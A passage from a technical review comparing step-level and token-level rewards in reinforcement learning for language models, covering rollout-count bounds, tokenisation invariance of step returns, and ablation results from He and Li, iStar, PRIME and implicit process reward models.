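He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, make a statistical argument for whole steps. They define a step's return as the difference in prefix value across it, as SPO does for a segment. By a standard inequality, the number of rollouts from each end that is enough to tell whether an effect of size $\Delta$ is positive or negative, with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, is

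$$N \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2} \log \frac{2}{\alpha}$$

For an effect of 0.3 and an error probability of 5%, this gives 82 rollouts. If ten tokens share the effect equally, each token has an effect of 0.03 and needs about 8,200 rollouts. There are also ten times as many effects to estimate, so the total number of rollouts rises a thousandfold. In general, splitting an effect equally among $m$ tokens multiplies the number of rollouts per estimate by $m^2$ and the total by $m^3$.

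The argument depends on credit being spread across tokens. He and Li acknowledge that a few decisive tokens may carry most of it, and SPO relies on the same assumption when it updates only uncertain tokens. If one of a step's ten tokens carried the whole effect of 0.3, judging that token would take no more rollouts than judging the step. Reinforcement learning also doesn't need the right sign for every token, because unbiased errors average out. The formula is therefore a better guide to the number of rollouts needed to measure individual effects than to the number needed for training.

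Even whole steps can have small effects. He and Li measured 30,000 steps by Qwen3-1.7B, using 128 rollouts to estimate each value. The average step changed the chance of success by +0.032 in successful solutions and −0.021 in failed ones, but the estimate for a single step can have a standard error as high as 0.06. They report that a third of the steps in successful solutions had negative returns, though some of these must be negative only because of noise.

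Because rollouts take so much compute, they also tested a signal that needs less, the rise in the model's probability for the correct answer after each step, which is close to PACR's reward. Its correlation with the rollout estimates was 0.25 in successful solutions and 0.21 in failed ones. Noise in the rollouts lowers these figures, so the true relationship is probably stronger. Still, an answer-probability reward seems to be only a rough substitute for a step's measured return.

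He and Li's other argument concerns *tokenisation*, the way a model's vocabulary divides text into tokens. The word "indivisible" can be one token or several, and "but" can be a different token with a space or a capital letter. Token scores change with these divisions, while the sum of the score changes across a step depends only on the values at its two ends:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big[V(h_j) - V(h_{j-1})\big] = V(h_m) - V(h_0)$$

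where $h_j$ is the text up to the step's $j$-th token. A step's return therefore survives a different division of its interior. The proof assumes that the values at the ends stay the same, although a language model reads tokens and might continue slightly differently after another tokenisation of the same text.

Any segment with fixed boundaries has this property, even one that stops mid-sentence rather than at the end of a semantic step. Moving a boundary changes the return, so step-level credit still depends on segmentation. He and Li handle this by prompting the model to write "### Step" headings, which raised its average accuracy from 43.4% to 43.8%.

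### Token rewards and step rewards in training

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, tested the choice of granularity on agents, where step boundaries are already clear. Each step is one turn, made up of the agent's reasoning and the action that follows. Their method, iStar, trains an implicit PRM alongside the agent, using DPO on pairs of better and worse attempts. Each turn's reward is the log-ratio for the whole turn. iStar compares that reward with those of all other turns in the group, then adds the result to an advantage based on the outcome.

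One ablation computes the rewards for tokens instead of turns. The figures are success rates, in per cent, for buying a requested item on a simulated shopping site (WebShop) and for solving box-pushing puzzles (VisualSokoban):

| Rewards | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Outcome and token rewards | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Outcome and step rewards | 89.1 | 93.0 |

Token rewards helped in both environments, but step rewards helped about twice as much. The researchers think token rewards add too much variance over long interactions. Another possible reason is that a token's score may not credit it for preparing a good action later in the same turn, whereas a step reward covers the whole turn.

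The ablation used one training seed. Over three seeds, iStar averaged 86.5% on WebShop, with a spread of 2.8 points, so the ablation's 89.1% was a fairly good run. PRIME, which uses token rewards, averaged 81.5% over three seeds. That supports the same conclusion, although PRIME also trains its reward model with a different loss. The result may not transfer to mathematics, where a solution has no turns and researchers must choose the steps themselves.

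Results from token rewards also depend on how well the reward model was trained. Gao and colleagues trained policies with rewards from two implicit PRMs. The policies scored 14.0 with a DPO-trained model and 16.3 with IPVRM, their model trained on every prefix, so better reward-model training added 2.3 points without larger steps. A distribution-level update, which also adjusts likely tokens that the policy didn't write, raised the score to 16.7. Individual token scores still failed to predict final results in the researchers' branching test, so the policy may have benefited mainly from better estimates for longer passages.

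Larger steps don't guarantee an improvement either. In a 2025 report on deductive reasoning, step rewards didn't help whether the researchers split solutions by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags. Since all three rules failed, the problem is more likely to be the rewards themselves than the step boundaries.
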